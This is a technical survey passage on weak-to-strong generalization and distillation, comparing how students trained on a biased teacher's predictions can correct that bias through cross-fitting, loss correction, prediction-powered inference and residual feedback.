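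Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analysed ridge regression, which fits a linear predictor with a penalty on the sum of its squared coefficients. The inputs have d independent, normally distributed coordinates, and the true coefficients are random, with squares that sum to about 1. The teacher learns from n labels with noise variance σ², and the student learns from the teacher's predictions at m fresh inputs. As d, n and m grow in proportion, the best penalty strength for the teacher is λ* = σ²d/n. If the teacher's penalty strength is at least λ*, the student cannot outperform the teacher with any penalty. If it is below λ* and m exceeds d, the student outperforms the teacher with any sufficiently small positive penalty.

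With unlimited target inputs, the student divides each of the teacher's coefficients by 1 + γ. Suppose that d/n = 0.5 and σ² = 1. A teacher without a penalty has no bias, but its squared error relative to the truth is 1, as large as the signal. A student with γ = 1 halves every coefficient, which gives a squared bias of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25, for an error of 0.5. The best penalised teacher, with λ = 0.5, has an error of 0.41, so the student recovers most of the accuracy lost to the teacher's poor tuning. If the teacher's coefficients were already too small, dividing them again would only increase the error.

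When there are fewer target inputs than coordinates, the student also loses part of the signal. It can then outperform the teacher only if its penalty lies between two positive limits and the teacher is noisy enough for the gain to outweigh that loss.

Moniri and Hassani also describe students that beat even an optimally tuned teacher. In one case, the student's penalty varies across coordinates and fits the truth better than the teacher's uniform penalty. In another, the student already has features from earlier training that the teacher could not learn. Both students have useful information that did not come from the teacher, so these cases are no reason to expect a student that only copies an oversmooth teacher to correct the teacher's bias.

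In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how fast the errors fall as the number of labels grows. In a random-feature model, the network's first layer keeps its random starting weights, and ridge regression fits only the output weights. Wu and colleagues assume that the eigenvalues and the target's components both decline as power laws, and that teacher and student inputs come from the same distribution.

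Take a case in which the squared size of the target's k-th component is k⁻³, the eigenvalues fall like k⁻², and both models have plenty of features. A teacher that effectively fits the first K components leaves out a squared error of order K⁻² and lets through noise of order K/n. The best choice is K = n^(1/3), which gives an error of order n^(−2/3). Two badly tuned teachers can both have errors of order n^(−1/3):

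- A rough teacher fits n^(2/3) components, and its error is nearly all variance. A student that fits only the first n^(1/3) components of its predictions reaches the best rate, n^(−2/3), provided it has at least about n^(2/3) unlabelled inputs.
- An oversmooth teacher fits n^(1/6) components, and its error is nearly all bias. No student that copies it achieves a better rate.

With a million labels and all constants ignored, both teachers have an error of about 0.01, but only the first can have a student with an error of 0.0001. A teacher's own error is therefore not enough to choose between them.

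More generally, Wu and colleagues show that if variance dominates the teacher's error, a student with a suitable penalty and width always improves the rate at which the error falls with more labels. In one of their simulations, the teacher's error did not fall with more labels, but the student's fell at the best possible rate. However, no student improved the rate of an optimally tuned teacher. A rough teacher is therefore no better than a well-tuned one, but it is a safer mistake because a student can still correct it.

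In one of their results, a wider student can sometimes improve the rate even when the labels contain no noise, provided the target is smooth enough. The student still does this by removing a kind of variance, so the result only appears to contradict the asymmetry. They count all of the teacher's error here as "bias" because their bias term includes everything that label noise does not cause. Part of that term is random, since a teacher with a limited number of features makes predictions that depend on which features it drew. Their conditions for an improvement hold only where this random part outweighs the systematic part.

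### Teachers that are too narrow

The number of features limits a teacher's capacity, so this random part matters when choosing the teacher's size. Oliveira and Paquette (2026) isolated it in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, using a set-up from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). The teacher has unlimited noise-free data, so its limited width is its only source of error. The student is infinitely wide, copies the teacher by gradient descent and stops early. Inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, where spherical harmonics replace sine waves and their degree replaces frequency.

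Suppose the target is a single harmonic of size 1 with eigenvalue s. On average over the draw of features, the teacher reproduces a share s/(s + ν) of it. This is the usual shrinkage factor, with an effective penalty ν that falls as the teacher gets wider. If the missing share is ε, the teacher's squared error is ε and its squared bias is ε². The remaining ε(1 − ε) is random error, mostly in finer patterns that are not part of the target. If ε is 1%, the squared bias is 0.01% and the random part is 0.99%.

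Gradient descent learns the finer patterns last, so a student that stops after learning the target but before learning these patterns has an error of order ε². For a degree-two target and a teacher with d³ features, the teacher's error is of order 1/d and the student's is of order 1/d². A student that trains too long also learns the stray patterns and eventually reproduces the teacher exactly. Choosing when to stop requires knowing the target's degree or having some real labels to test against.

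Medvedev and colleagues had already proved that the student's error cannot fall below the order of ε². A comparison of lengths shows why. If a function's length is its root-mean-square size and the truth has length 1, then by Pythagoras the teacher has length √(1 − ε), because it is the closest function to the truth in its class. A student trained this way can only shrink the teacher's components, so it is no longer than the teacher. Its distance from the truth is therefore at least 1 − √(1 − ε), which is at least ε/2, so its squared error is at least ε²/4. A chain of students, each copying the one before, is subject to the same limit, because every copy shrinks the function further.

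Oliveira and Paquette prove their results for formulas that approximate the two errors and assume that the errors of actual networks approach these formulas as d grows. Their simulations in 8, 16 and 28 dimensions agreed closely with the formulas.

The full gain also depends on having a simple target. Oliveira and Paquette add a small degree-four component to a degree-two target. With d⁵ features and a degree-four component whose squared size is of order d⁻⁵, the teacher can represent both components. But by the time the student has learned the degree-four component, it has also fit some of the teacher's random error, and its best possible error is of order ε^(5/3) instead of ε².

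With only d³ features, the teacher cannot represent the target's degree-four component. If the squared size of that component is of order 1/d, the errors of the teacher and of the best student are both of order 1/d, so training on the teacher's outputs reduces the error by at most a constant factor. Those outputs contain almost none of the missing component, so the student cannot recover it at any stopping time and can learn it only from real labels.

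## Correcting the teacher once with labelled data

Correcting the teacher once takes the least computation of any way to use real labels against its bias. It needs at most a few extra teacher fits, whereas residual feedback refits the teacher in every round. One correction can be enough for a simple student, but it usually removes only part of the bias for a flexible student.

### Two ways copying fails

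*Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (Dao, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) treats distillation as estimation with a nuisance function, an unknown function needed for the calculation but not itself the goal. For a classifier, this function is p₀(x), the true probability of each class at input x. Copying the teacher means using its probabilities p̂(x) in place of p₀(x). The paper identifies two ways this can fail and constructs a worst case for each.

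In the first case, the teacher underfits. It ignores x and predicts the observed frequency of each class divided by 1 + λ, where the penalty λ falls slowly, like n^(−1/4). The student is a constant that matches the logarithms of these probabilities. At λ = 0.1, every log-probability is too low by log 1.1, or about 0.095. The student's squared error falls like 1/√n, although a rate of 1/n is possible with the same labels.

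In the second case, the teacher overfits, and the student trains on the same examples. The student receives the teacher's probabilities only at inputs whose labels the teacher has fitted. Those probabilities can be far from p₀ even if the teacher predicts well on new inputs. In this worst case, the student's error does not go to zero, however much data there is.

Reusing data is not always harmful. In *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) study generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression. Their teacher has all the student's input variables plus others. A student that copies this teacher ends up the same as one trained on the labels, even when the teacher and student are trained on the same finite dataset. The teacher's outputs are less noisy than the labels, so training on them converges more efficiently. There is no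 bias to correct, and a correction based on labels would only add their noise back.

### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting deals with the overfitting teacher:

1. Split the labelled data into equal parts, or folds. Dao and colleagues use ten.
2. For each fold, fit a teacher to all the other folds and record its predictions on this one.
3. Train one student on all the data, using predictions from teachers that never saw the example in question.

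Without cross-fitting, Dao and colleagues' bound on the student's error grows with the complexity of both the teacher's class and the student's. Cross-fitting removes the dependence on the teacher's class, which can be a large improvement when the teacher is a big network and the student a small one. But it does not correct underfitting, because all ten teachers share the same bias.

### Loss correction

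Loss correction deals with the underfitting teacher by changing the student's targets. For each class, let y be 1 if the example belongs to the class and 0 otherwise. Instead of log p̂(x), the student fits

log p̂(x) + γ(x)(y − p̂(x)).

The full correction uses γ = 1/p̂, the slope of the logarithm at p̂. The target, averaged over the labels, is then log p̂ + (p₀ − p̂)/p̂, the first-order approximation to log p₀. In the example with λ = 0.1, this reduces the error in each log-probability from 0.095 to about 0.005.

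The full correction is very noisy for rare classes. Suppose the true probability is 0.02 and the teacher predicts 0.01. Copying the teacher gives a log-probability of −4.61, while the true value is −3.91. The full correction brings the average target to −3.61, which more than halves the error. But the individual targets are 94.4 for the 2% of examples in the class and −5.6 for the rest, with a standard deviation of 14. The student would have to average over about 2,200 similar examples to reduce the standard error to 0.3.

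Dao and colleagues therefore use a weaker correction,

γ = (1/p̂) · α/(α + (y − p̂)²),

and choose α on held-out data. At α = 0 the student simply copies, and a very large α gives the full correction. In between, the formula shrinks the correction most where label and teacher disagree most. This keeps the noise down, but the correction no longer matches the teacher's error on average.

The error bound for combining cross-fitting with loss correction has two parts. The first grows with the complexity of the student's class and the size of the corrections, and shrinks as the number of labels increases. The second is the teacher's error multiplied by the part of the full correction that γ leaves out. With the full correction, the teacher's error contributes only a term of the order of its square, so a teacher that is off by 0.1 adds an error of order 0.01.

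Dao and colleagues tested both methods on five tabular datasets, with random forests as teachers and students. On credit data, with a 500-tree teacher that was prone to overfitting, cross-fitting raised the student's AUC by up to 4 percentage points. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.) On census data, loss correction consistently helped when they made the teacher underfit by limiting the depth of its trees, and students of the shallower teachers outperformed those teachers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the two methods together raised a small network's accuracy by up to 1.5% when the teacher overfitted. Most of that gain came from cross-fitting, so the evidence that loss correction corrects for a teacher's underfitting comes mainly from the random-forest experiments.

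For regression with squared loss, the corrected target is p̂ + γ(y − p̂), where p̂ is now the teacher's prediction. Full correction (γ = 1) gives the label y and discards the teacher's prediction. A smaller γ mixes the two and leaves a fraction 1 − γ of the teacher's bias. The teacher can therefore contribute more in regression if it also predicts at unlabelled inputs.

### Prediction-powered inference

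Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a few labels with many unlabelled inputs to estimate quantities such as a population mean. They average the teacher's predictions g over N unlabelled inputs, then subtract its mean error on n labelled ones:

(1/N) Σⱼ g(x̃ⱼ) − (1/n) Σᵢ (g(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

The result is unbiased however wrong the teacher is, and its variance is

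Var(g − y)/n + Var(g)/N.

Survey statisticians have long used the same formula under the name "difference estimator".

Suppose the teacher's predictions average 52 over 10,000 unlabelled inputs, and on 100 labelled inputs they are 2 too high on average. The corrected estimate of the mean label is then 50. If the standard deviation is 10 for the labels, 9 for the predictions and 4 for the errors, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.41, compared with 1.0 for the average of the 100 labels. Matching that precision with labels alone would take about 600 labelled inputs.

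With few labels, the correction can add more error through variance than it removes by reducing bias. The table gives root-mean-square errors for the same standard deviations, with a true teacher bias of either 0.5 or 2.

| Labels | Labels alone | Corrected | Uncorrected, bias 0.5 | Uncorrected, bias 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.27 | 0.51 | 2.00 |
| 64 | 1.25 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 2.00 |
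| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 2.00 |

A bias of 2 is worth correcting even with ten labels, but a bias of 0.5 only with more than 64.

A poor teacher can also make the corrected estimate worse than one from the labels alone. If the teacher's errors had a standard deviation of 12, the standard error with 100 labels would be 1.2, compared with 1.0 from the labels alone. Multiplying the predictions in both sums by a weight can prevent this. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, and that a suitable weight keeps the variance no higher than with labels alone. In this example, a weight of about 0.23 gives a standard error of 0.98.

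Here too, the teacher must not have trained on the n labels. If there is no ready-made teacher, some of the labels can be set aside to train one. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) presents an alternative that also needs no pre-trained model, and finds it consistently more powerful than setting labels aside.

### From a mean to a trained student

The same subtraction works on a training loss. The student's loss is the sum of two terms. The first is its mismatch with the teacher on unlabelled inputs. The second is a correction on labelled inputs, equal to its mismatch with the label minus its mismatch with the teacher. *Context-Aware Doubly-Robust Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) describes a close variant in which the first term also covers the labelled inputs. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) applies this variant to image generators that learn from preferences.

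For squared loss and a student that is linear in a fixed set of features, this amounts to correcting one average per feature, the mean of the teacher's error times that feature. A straight line in one variable needs only two averages, the mean error and the mean of the error times x. Apart from sampling noise, the student is then the line that best fits the true function, whatever else is wrong with the teacher. Each additional feature requires estimating one more average from the same labels.

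With this correction, a flexible student network can lower its loss without limit. Suppose the label at some input is 2 and the teacher predicts 1. If the student predicts f, the correction there is (f − 2)² − (f − 1)² = 3 − 2f, which keeps falling as f grows. The student can therefore keep lowering its loss by raising f, if it can do so without changing its predictions at nearby unlabelled inputs.

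Su, Zhou and Huang (2026) found this problem in the simulations for *Prediction-Powered Regression via Calibration*, which used 100 input variables, 700 training labels and 10,000 pseudo-labels. With neural networks, the subtracted loss did worse than labels alone in 24 of 28 settings. They had fixed the weight on the predictions at 1.

Tuning the correction's weight seems to help. In *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) apply the correction at each gradient step and adjust its weight during training. In one test, they trained a network to estimate people's ages using about 700 labelled and 16,500 unlabelled photographs, with a teacher that had seen few faces under 30. Adding the teacher's labels without a correction did worse than using the real labels alone. Training with the correction did better than both, and adjusting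 the weight during training improved the results further.

Unlabelled data can't remove all the noise from such a correction. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that the variance of any unbiased gradient of this kind stays above a floor of order 1/n, however many pseudo-labels there are, except in a special case of perfect correlation. They therefore apply only a share a of the correction, which leaves a share 1 − a of the bias. With unlimited pseudo-labels, the best choice is

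a = B²/(B² + S/n),

where B is the size of the teacher's bias in the gradient and S/n is the variance floor. The same reasoning applies to the mean in the table. With 64 labels and a bias of 0.5, half the correction gives an error of 0.36, whereas full correction and no correction both give 0.51.

Frankel and colleagues tested the method on a reward model, which scores a language model's answers by how much people would like them. Only 5% of the examples had human labels. The table gives accuracy on held-out human preferences.

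| Teacher's agreement with people | Labels alone | Pooled without correction | Shoham and colleagues' method | Partial correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% (random) | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Partial correction performed best in every row, even with a random teacher. Such a teacher has no useful information, so some of the gain must come from something else, perhaps a regularising effect on training.

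Su and colleagues use the labelled data to learn how the true label depends on both the input and the pseudo-label, which avoids the subtraction. They then apply this calibration to the unlabelled data and train the student on the calibrated labels. When calibrated and real labels carried equal weight per example, the student had lower error than one trained on the real labels alone in all 28 simulated settings. Its excess error fell by 73% to 84% when the pseudo-labels were nearly perfect and by 0.5% to 5.5% when they were pure noise, so a small gain doesn't prove that the teacher helped. On homeless counts in Los Angeles, calibration reduced the error by 4% to 6% for all 24 teachers.

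Calibration works best when the teacher's error is easier to learn than the true function. With an oversmooth teacher, the error is often harder, because it consists mostly of fine detail that is hard to learn.

### What each method needs

| Method | Labels | Inputs | Access to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-fitting | The teacher's training labels | The teacher's training inputs | Full: one refit per fold |
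| Loss correction | One at every corrected input, unseen by the teacher or cross-fitted | Labelled inputs only | Predicted probabilities |
| Prediction-powered mean or loss | Unseen by the teacher | Labelled and unlabelled inputs from the same distribution | Predictions on both sets |
| Calibration | Unseen by the teacher | Labelled and unlabelled inputs from the same distribution | Predictions on both sets |

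Cross-fitting is impossible with a teacher that one can only query, but it is also unnecessary if that teacher never saw the labels.

Under covariate shift, the labelled errors have to be reweighted to match the target distribution, as when measuring the teacher's bias, and this makes the correction noisier. In the earlier example, where one region has 5% of the source inputs and half of the target inputs, errors in that region get a weight of 10, and 100 labels are worth only about 19 from the target distribution.

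### What one pass leaves behind

Subtracting the teacher's mean error corrects its average prediction but can leave errors at individual inputs. For the window-average teacher of x² with width 0.6, the mean error is −0.009, so the correction raises every prediction by 0.009. The prediction in the middle is then 0.039 too high, and the one at the right-hand edge is still 0.26 too low. Correcting each region separately would help, but each correction would rely on fewer labels.

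Another option is to fit a second model to the teacher's errors and add its predictions to the teacher's. Su and colleagues mention two recent examples. Li and Zhang estimate the correction by local smoothing, while Zhou models the residuals and uses validation data to choose between the original and corrected predictions. But if the second model is as smooth as the teacher, it shrinks the correction too. With a linear smoother, it recovers only a share t of the missing 1 − t.

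| Running example, λ = 1 | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| Kept by the teacher, t | 50% | 9.1% |
| Added by one correction, t(1 − t) | 25% | 8.3% |
| Still missing, (1 − t)² | 25% | 82.6% |

One correction halves the bias in A but removes only a tenth of the bias in B. Removing most of the bias in B takes either a more flexible correction model or many more passes with the same one.

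## Running the residual feedback loop

Residual feedback makes all of those passes with the same teacher. For kernel methods, Yamamoto and Wainwright prove that the loop can remove a fixed teacher's bias as the number of labels grows. However, they compare it only with copying the teacher, and a simpler use of the same labels does equally well in the setting of their proof.

### One round of the loop

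The loop needs the n labelled source examples, the m unlabelled target inputs, a teacher that can be refitted, a step size η and a starting student f⁰. Round k has five steps:

1. Compute the student's residuals on the source data, eᵢ = fᵏ(xᵢ) − yᵢ.
2. Refit the teacher, with these residuals in place of the labels. Call the result ĝ.
3. Evaluate ĝ at the target inputs. The value ĝ(x̃ⱼ) is an estimate of the student's error there, fᵏ(x̃ⱼ) − f₀(x̃ⱼ).
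4. Subtract a multiple of the estimated error, which gives uⱼ = fᵏ(x̃ⱼ) − ηĝ(x̃ⱼ).
5. Project back into the student class by minimising (1/2η) Σⱼ (uⱼ − f(x̃ⱼ))² + Pen(f). The minimiser is the next student, fᵏ⁺¹.

For losses other than squared loss, the residual is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. In logistic regression, for example, it is the predicted probability minus the label.

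If ĝ were exact at every target input, these steps would be proximal gradient descent, a standard way to minimise a loss plus a penalty, and would lead to the oracle student f†. But f₀ is unknown, so the loop must use the teacher's estimate instead.

In the first round, if the student starts at zero and η = 1, the residuals are −yᵢ, a linear teacher returns −Ty, and the student fits Ty, which is the same as copying. Without a student penalty, the second round is the same as the correction with a second model at the end of the previous section. In the running example (λ = 1), a kernel ridge student with γ = 0.01 has 49.5% of component A after one round, 74.0% after two and 86.1% after three, and it settles at 98.0%. It has 8.3%, 15.1% and 20.7% of component B after the same three rounds, and settles at 47.6%.

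Yamamoto and Wainwright describe the teacher as "pretrained" and "blackbox", which could mislead a practitioner, because step 2 retrains it on new responses in every round. A model that one can only query for predictions is therefore not enough. The loop requires the teacher's fitting procedure and the source labels.

### The fixed point, and how the loop differs from boosting

A student is a fixed point if a further round leaves it unchanged. With a differentiable penalty, this happens exactly when

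ĝ + z = 0,

where ĝ is the vector of estimated errors at the target inputs and z is the gradient of the penalty with respect to the student's predictions there. The step size has dropped out. It affects whether the loop arrives and how fast, but not where a fixed point lies.

Without a penalty, a flexible student stops changing once the teacher, refitted to the residuals, predicts zero. The student need not resemble the teacher's own fit to the labels. For a linear teacher the condition is Tf̂ = Ty, where f̂ is the student's values at the source inputs, so smoothing these values gives the same result as smoothing the labels. Solving for f̂ is like sharpening a photograph when the lens blur is known, and both amplify noise.

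Boosting also fits a model to residuals repeatedly, but the boosted model is the sum of all those fits. It therefore grows each round, and practitioners usually have to stop it early to prevent overfitting. With a teacher of eight trees, 50 rounds of boosting would produce a model of 400 trees. Residual feedback discards each teacher fit after use and keeps only the student, which stays in the same class throughout and so could still be a short formula after 50 rounds.

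The loop can still overfit. The student's function class and penalty limit overfitting, as early stopping does in boosting. If the student is very flexible and has almost no penalty, the fixed point undoes the teacher's smoothing of both the signal and the noise.

### Which part of the teacher's bias remains

In their Theorem 1, Yamamoto and Wainwright bound the distance between a fixed point f̂ and the oracle student f†. For squared loss the bound is

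‖f̂ − f†‖² ≤ ⟨f̂ − f†, (f̂ − f̃₀) − ĝ⟩,

with the norm and inner product again averaged over the target inputs. The bracket f̂ − f̃₀ is the student's true error and ĝ is the teacher's estimate of it. The corresponding bound for copying has the teacher's error on the whole function, Ty − f̃₀, in the same place.

The proof is short. The oracle student satisfies the fixed-point condition with the true error in place of the estimate, so its penalty gradient is −(f† − f̃₀), while that of f̂ is −ĝ. For a convex penalty, the inner product of f̂ − f† with the difference between the two gradients cannot be negative. This gives

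⟨f̂ − f†, (f† − f̃₀) − ĝ⟩ ≥ 0,

and adding ‖f̂ − f†‖² to both sides gives the bound. The argument uses the teacher's estimate only at the fixed point. A teacher whose estimates are poor in early rounds does no lasting harm if the loop still arrives. The theorem needs the same convexity condition as the bound for copying.

Corollary 1 splits the teacher's error into noise and bias. Let g* = f₀ − f† be the part of the truth that the oracle student misses because of its class or penalty. Both methods satisfy

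‖f̂ − f†‖² ≤ 2⟨f̂ − f†, v⟩ + B²,

where v is the noise in the teacher's fit and B² is a mean squared bias. For a linear teacher, v has the same size in both methods. The difference is in the function that the teacher has to estimate:

- In copying, B is the teacher's bias on all of f₀.
- In residual feedback, B is the teacher's bias on f̂ − f₀ = (f̂ − f†) − g*, the student's remaining error.

Suppose the teacher loses half of every pattern. If f₀ has size 1, a student that copies the teacher has a bias of 0.5. If the student's remaining error has size 0.1, the bias in the teacher's feedback is 0.05.

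Yamamoto and Wainwright summarise this by saying that the bias in feedback involves only g*. That needs a condition, because f̂ − f† appears on both sides of the inequality. Take a teacher that always predicts zero, and a student that can express f₀ exactly, so that g* = 0. The bound then reads ‖f̂ − f†‖² ≤ ‖f̂ − f†‖², which is true of any student at all. The corollary becomes informative if the teacher never misses more than a share q < 1 of any error. Ignoring noise and covariate shift, one then gets

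‖f̂ − f†‖ ≤ q‖f̂ − f†‖ + q‖g*‖, so ‖f̂ − f†‖ ≤ (q/(1 − q)) ‖g*‖.

With q = 0.5, the student ends up at most as far from the oracle student as the oracle student is from the truth. With q = 0.909, the teacher's loss on component B, the limit is ten times that distance. If the student can express nearly all of f₀, g* is small and even a poor teacher suffices.

Residual feedback may not improve a simple student. Let f₀(x) = x², with source inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1 and target inputs spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7. The teacher is the window average of width 0.6, and the student is an unpenalised straight line. The best line on the target is x − 0.237. Copying gives x − 0.207 on average, which is 0.03 too high, and residual feedback gives exactly the same line. The window average reproduces straight lines exactly on the target range, so all its bias comes from the curvature of x². A straight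 line cannot represent that curvature, so it stays in the residuals after any number of rounds. If the teacher had also shrunk straight lines towards zero, as a ridge penalty does, feedback would have corrected that part of the bias.

### The exact answer for kernel students

For a kernel ridge student and a linear teacher, one component at a time is enough to see the result. Suppose the component has true size v, the student currently has size c, and the source and target inputs share eigenvectors. The teacher's estimate of the error is t(c − v), where t = s/(s + λ). The gradient of the student's penalty is (γ/s̃)c. At the fixed point the two add to zero:

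t(c − v) + (γ/s̃)c = 0.

Solving for c gives

c = v · a/(a + γ), with a = s̃t = s̃s/(s + λ).

The student therefore misses a share γ/(a + γ). Without covariate shift, s̃ = s, so a = s²/(s + λ). The missing share goes to zero with γ for every component with a > 0. A student that copies the teacher always misses at least 1 − t.

The share kept also equals s̃/(s̃ + γ/t), which is what the same student would keep if it learned from true target labels with a penalty of γ/t. The teacher understates every error by the factor t, but the student's penalty acts at full strength, so the penalty is in effect too heavy, doubled for component A and multiplied by 11 for B. A penalty that suits a student trained on real labels will usually be much too large for the loop.

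In matrix form, the student's prediction is again a weighted sum of similarities to the target inputs. The fixed-point condition for the weights is

T(K̃ₙₘθ − y) + mγθ = 0,

where K̃ₙₘ is the n × m matrix of similarities between source and target inputs under the student's kernel. If the matrix below is invertible, Yamamoto and Wainwright get

θ̂ = (TK̃ₙₘ + mγI)⁻¹Ty.

The formula for copying has K̃ where this one has TK̃ₙₘ. Feedback allows for the teacher's distortion by applying the same distortion to the student's own functions. The formula also means that nobody has to run the loop in this case, since one can solve a single linear system instead. Outside the commuting case, it gives the exact error for any f₀ = Σⱼ θ*ⱼK̃(·, x̃ⱼ). The mean squared error is the sum of a squared bias and a variance:

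(1/m)‖mγK̃(TK̃ₙₘ + mγI)⁻¹θ*‖² + (σ²/m)‖K̃(TK̃ₙₘ + mγI)⁻¹T‖².

In the commuting case, each component adds (σ²/n)(s̃/s)(a/(a + γ))² to the variance. The table shows the result for the running example, with no covariate shift, both components of size 1 and n = 100 labels.

| Student | A kept | B kept | Squared bias | Variance ÷ (σ²/n) | Error if σ = 1 | Error if σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
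| Copying, γ = 0 | 50% | 9.1% | 1.076 | 0.26 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Feedback, γ = 0.1 | 83% | 8.3% | 0.868 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 1.57 |
| Feedback, γ = 0.01 | 98% | 48% | 0.275 | 1.19 | 0.29 | 1.46 |
| Feedback, γ = 0.001 | 99.8% | 90% | 0.010 | 1.81 | 0.028 | 1.82 |

With moderate noise, feedback at γ = 0.001 cuts the error almost fortyfold. With a noise standard deviation of 10, copying has the lowest error in the table. The loop restores the noise in B along with the signal, because the teacher shrinks both by the same factor. At γ = 0.1, the loop keeps slightly less of B than copying without a penalty does, so a poorly chosen penalty can make the loop do little for the components that most need correction.

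### How fast the error falls

Theorem 2 in *Residual-as-Teacher* turns these formulas into rates. The teacher and student both use kernel ridge regression with the same kernel. The teacher's penalty λ is fixed, while the student's penalty γ is free. The k-th eigenvalue falls like k^(−2α) on the source inputs and like k^(−2β) on the target inputs, with α > ½ and ½ < β < α + ½. The true function has a norm of at most R in the kernel's function class, where R ≥ 1, and n is at least λ^(−1−1/(2α)). Yamamoto and Wainwright prove that there are a kernel and sets of inputs for which all of the following hold, up to constant factors:

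- **Feedback.** With γ = (1/λ)(σ²/(nR²))^(2(α+β)/(2α+1)), the worst-case expected squared error on the target inputs is at most R²(σ²/(nR²))^(2β/(2α+1)).
- **Copying.** The worst-case error is at least R² times a positive constant that does not depend on n. This holds for every γ, even one chosen with knowledge of f₀.
- **Any method.** No method that uses the same source labels and unlabelled target inputs can have a worst-case error below the smaller of feedback's rate and R². This part assumes m = n and also requires n to be at least (R²/σ²)^(1/(2α)).

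The exponents follow from counting components. Once the eigenvalues are below λ, a is roughly k^(−2(α+β))/λ. Feedback recovers a component if a is larger than γ, so it recovers about the first

k* = (λγ)^(−1/(2(α+β)))

of them. The largest component it loses has a squared size of about R²k*^(−2β). Each recovered component adds noise of about (σ²/n)k^(2α−2β), for a total of (σ²/n)k*^(2α−2β+1). These two errors balance at k* = (nR²/σ²)^(1/(2α+1)), which gives both the rate and the recommended γ. The teacher's λ affects the result only through its product with γ, so a teacher with twice the penalty needs a student with half the penalty.

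For example, let α = β = 1, σ = R = 1 and λ = 0.1. With 1,000 labels, the loop recovers about 10 components, the recommended γ is 0.001, and the error is of order 0.01. With a million labels, it recovers about 100 components at γ = 10⁻⁷, and the error is of order 0.0001. The right γ depends on the noise level, R and both decay rates, which practitioners seldom know. The theorem proves that a good γ exists but gives no way to find it without target labels.

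The theorem also shows when covariate shift hurts. If α = β, there is no shift, and the error of feedback falls at the usual rate for kernel regression, n^(−2α/(2α+1)). In the other cases, Yamamoto and Wainwright compare feedback with an idealised student that has real labels at the target inputs and whose error falls like n^(−2β/(2β+1)).

| Case | Feedback from source labels | Idealised student with target labels | Orders of magnitude at n = 10,000 |
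|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful shift (α = 1.5, β = 1) | n^(−0.50) | n^(−0.67) | 0.01 against 0.002 |
| No shift (α = β = 1) | n^(−0.67) | n^(−0.67) | 0.002 for both |
| Helpful shift (α = 1, β = 1.25) | n^(−0.83) | n^(−0.71) | 0.0005 against 0.001 |

The ratio s̃/s in the variance explains why a shift can help. If the source eigenvalues fall more slowly than the target eigenvalues, fine patterns vary strongly over the labelled inputs, so the loop can measure them well, and they contribute little at the target inputs, where the error is evaluated. Under a harmful shift, the reverse is true.

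Two sets of simulations agree with the theory. In the first, Yamamoto and Wainwright drew target inputs from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and source inputs from one with a standard deviation of 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1. They built the kernel from a finite set of Hermite polynomials, for which the eigenvalues fall approximately as the theorem assumes. Feedback's error fell at the predicted rate in all three cases, while copying's error levelled off. When the source standard deviation was 1.1, which is a helpful shift, feedback's error fell faster than α or β alone would predict.

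The second set departs from the theorem's assumptions. The target inputs were uniform on [0, 1], and the source inputs followed a Beta(a, 1) distribution with a = 0.2, 1 or 2, which places 13%, 50% or 75% of them in the right half of the interval. Teacher and student used Laplace kernels, which measure similarity by exp(−|x − x′|/ν). The teacher's ν was larger, so its kernel was smoother. As before, copying stopped improving in every configuration, while feedback continued to improve. The plotted errors are divided by their values at the smallest sample size, so they show how quickly each method improves but not which has the lower error at a given n.

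### Retuning the teacher instead

Copying's constant error depends on λ. With γ = 0, a copying student misses a share λ/(s + λ) of each component, and a component of norm R has a squared size of s̃R². The worst-case squared bias is therefore the largest value of

R²s̃λ²/(s + λ)²

over all components. Without covariate shift this expression peaks at s = λ, where it equals R²λ/4. For R = 1, the floor is at most 0.25 when λ = 1 and at most 0.00025 when λ = 0.001. It stays constant in the theorem only because λ stays constant.

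If λ is allowed to fall as labels accumulate, the gap between the methods closes. A teacher recovers the components whose eigenvalues exceed λ, about the first λ^(−1/(2α)) of them. Setting this number equal to the best k* gives

λ = (σ²/(nR²))^(2α/(2α+1)),

or λ = 0.01 for 1,000 labels in the example above. A student that copies this teacher with almost no penalty of its own has an error of the same order as feedback, under harmful and helpful shifts alike. The theorem is thus a comparison between a student that one can tune and a teacher that one cannot. Where both are tunable, it gives no reason to prefer the loop.

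As in the earlier cosine example, the best λ depends on where the target inputs lie. Wang gives formulas for functions on [0, 1] whose slopes have a limited mean square, with source inputs spread evenly. The best λ is of order (σ²/(R²n))^(2/3) if the target inputs are also spread evenly, and σ²/(R²n) if the target is a single point. With σ = R = 1 and 1,000 labels, these are about 0.01 and 0.001. Wang's selection method can choose λ without target labels.

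The best argument for the loop is that many teachers cannot be retuned. A fitting service may accept data and return predictions without exposing its penalty. A teacher may also be biased because its model class is small, such as shallow trees, and no larger version may be available. For these teachers, the loop is a way to adjust the amount of smoothing from outside. However, the teacher must accept new responses to fit in every round, which rules out most large pretrained models that people use only through queries.

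### Fitting the student directly to the source labels

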